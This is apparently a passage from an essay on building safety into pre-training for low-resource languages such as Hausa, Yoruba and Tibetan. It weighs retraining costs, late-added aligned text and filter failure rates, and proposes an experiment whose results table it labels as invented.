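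### The price of moving safety earlier

The main reason to build safety into pre-training for rare languages is that later corrections often don't work in them. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), a review of recent findings, reports that safety patches made only in English often fail to carry over to low-resource languages. A developer who can't reliably patch a model in Yoruba has a strong reason to make the base model safer in that language.

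The same fact makes mistakes in pre-training more serious. Suppose the rewriting model turned every Hausa page about herbal medicine into a warning, even the pages with sound advice. If those pages had been fine-tuning examples, the developer could correct a few thousand of them and run SFT again. Because they are pre-training text, the developer must either repeat some of the pre-training and all the later stages, or try to patch the model in a language where patches work badly.

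Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Computing time rises roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 280 times as much, or 5.5 million hours. No company would repeat a training run of that size just to correct the model's Hausa.

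The synthetic text may not need to be present throughout pre-training. Tice and colleagues also tried adding it only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic. After SFT and DPO, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the text was present throughout. Average scores on general ability fell by 2 points when the text was added late and by 4 when it was present throughout. By simple proportion, the extra billion tokens takes less than 40 hours on an H100. Adding aligned text late therefore avoids most of the computation of retraining, though the evidence comes from small English models and a test unrelated to fraud letters.

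Rewriting the text also takes computing power. Liang and colleagues used 2,048 GPUs, which took 48 hours to produce the 10 billion tokens and one day to train the 8B model. If all the GPUs ran throughout, preparing the text used twice as much computing as training on it.

Filters are a harder problem, because they are likely to work worst in the languages with the least text. Suppose a language has a million web pages, 20,000 of them harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 5% of good ones removes 18,000 harmful pages and 49,000 good ones. If the filter handles the language badly, it might catch only half the harmful pages and wrongly flag 20% of the good ones, missing 10,000 harmful pages and removing 196,000 good ones. A developer collecting English text can replace lost pages from the next crawl, but one collecting Yoruba text may have nothing to replace them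 with.

The lost fifth would probably also be skewed towards pages that help a model distinguish harmful text from text that merely sounds alarming. If a filter can't make that distinction, as Balani and Panda's classifier couldn't in Amharic, it will tend to remove health advice, crime reports and warnings about fraud.

For now, the most sensible approach for a rare language is probably to pre-train on as much lightly filtered real text as possible, add aligned text near the end of pre-training, and keep post-hoc safety training. No study has tested that combination.

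### Separating more text from better text

Existing studies have not tested adding text and aligning it together. The ALMA comparison added unaligned text, and Liang and colleagues' smaller experiment only aligned existing text. A proper experiment would vary both at once in a rare language.

The experiment needs no new text, because researchers can create scarcity by withholding part of the Tibetan corpus. They could start with six copies of one base model and continue pre-training each on either half or all of the corpus, in one of three forms: the original text, text with only its grammar and formatting cleaned up, or text that is both cleaned and aligned. The cleaned-only version would show how much of the benefit comes from cleaning. All six copies should train on the same total number of tokens, with extra English filling the gap for those that get half the corpus, and then go through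 identical safety training.

The table gives invented results, as harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts in Tibetan.

| Tibetan text | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the corpus | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Whole corpus | 18 | 17 | 8 |

In this example, doubling the text prevents 6 harmful answers and cleaning it prevents 1. Aligning the text prevents another 3 when the model is trained on half the corpus, but 9 when it is trained on all of it. That pattern would mean a model has to handle the language fairly well before aligned text helps much, so developers should collect text first. If aligning helped just as much with half the corpus, they could start on both at once.

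The prompts should come from Tibetan speakers, in matched harmful and harmless pairs like the Minionese ones. Researchers would also have to count irrelevant answers separately and repeat each run several times, which Tice and colleagues couldn't afford.

A seventh copy, trained on the whole original corpus plus aligned text in English only, would be worth the expense. If it did as well as the copy with aligned Tibetan, alignment would be transferring from English through the shared representation, and developers wouldn't need to rewrite anything in the thousands of languages that no model can yet write well.
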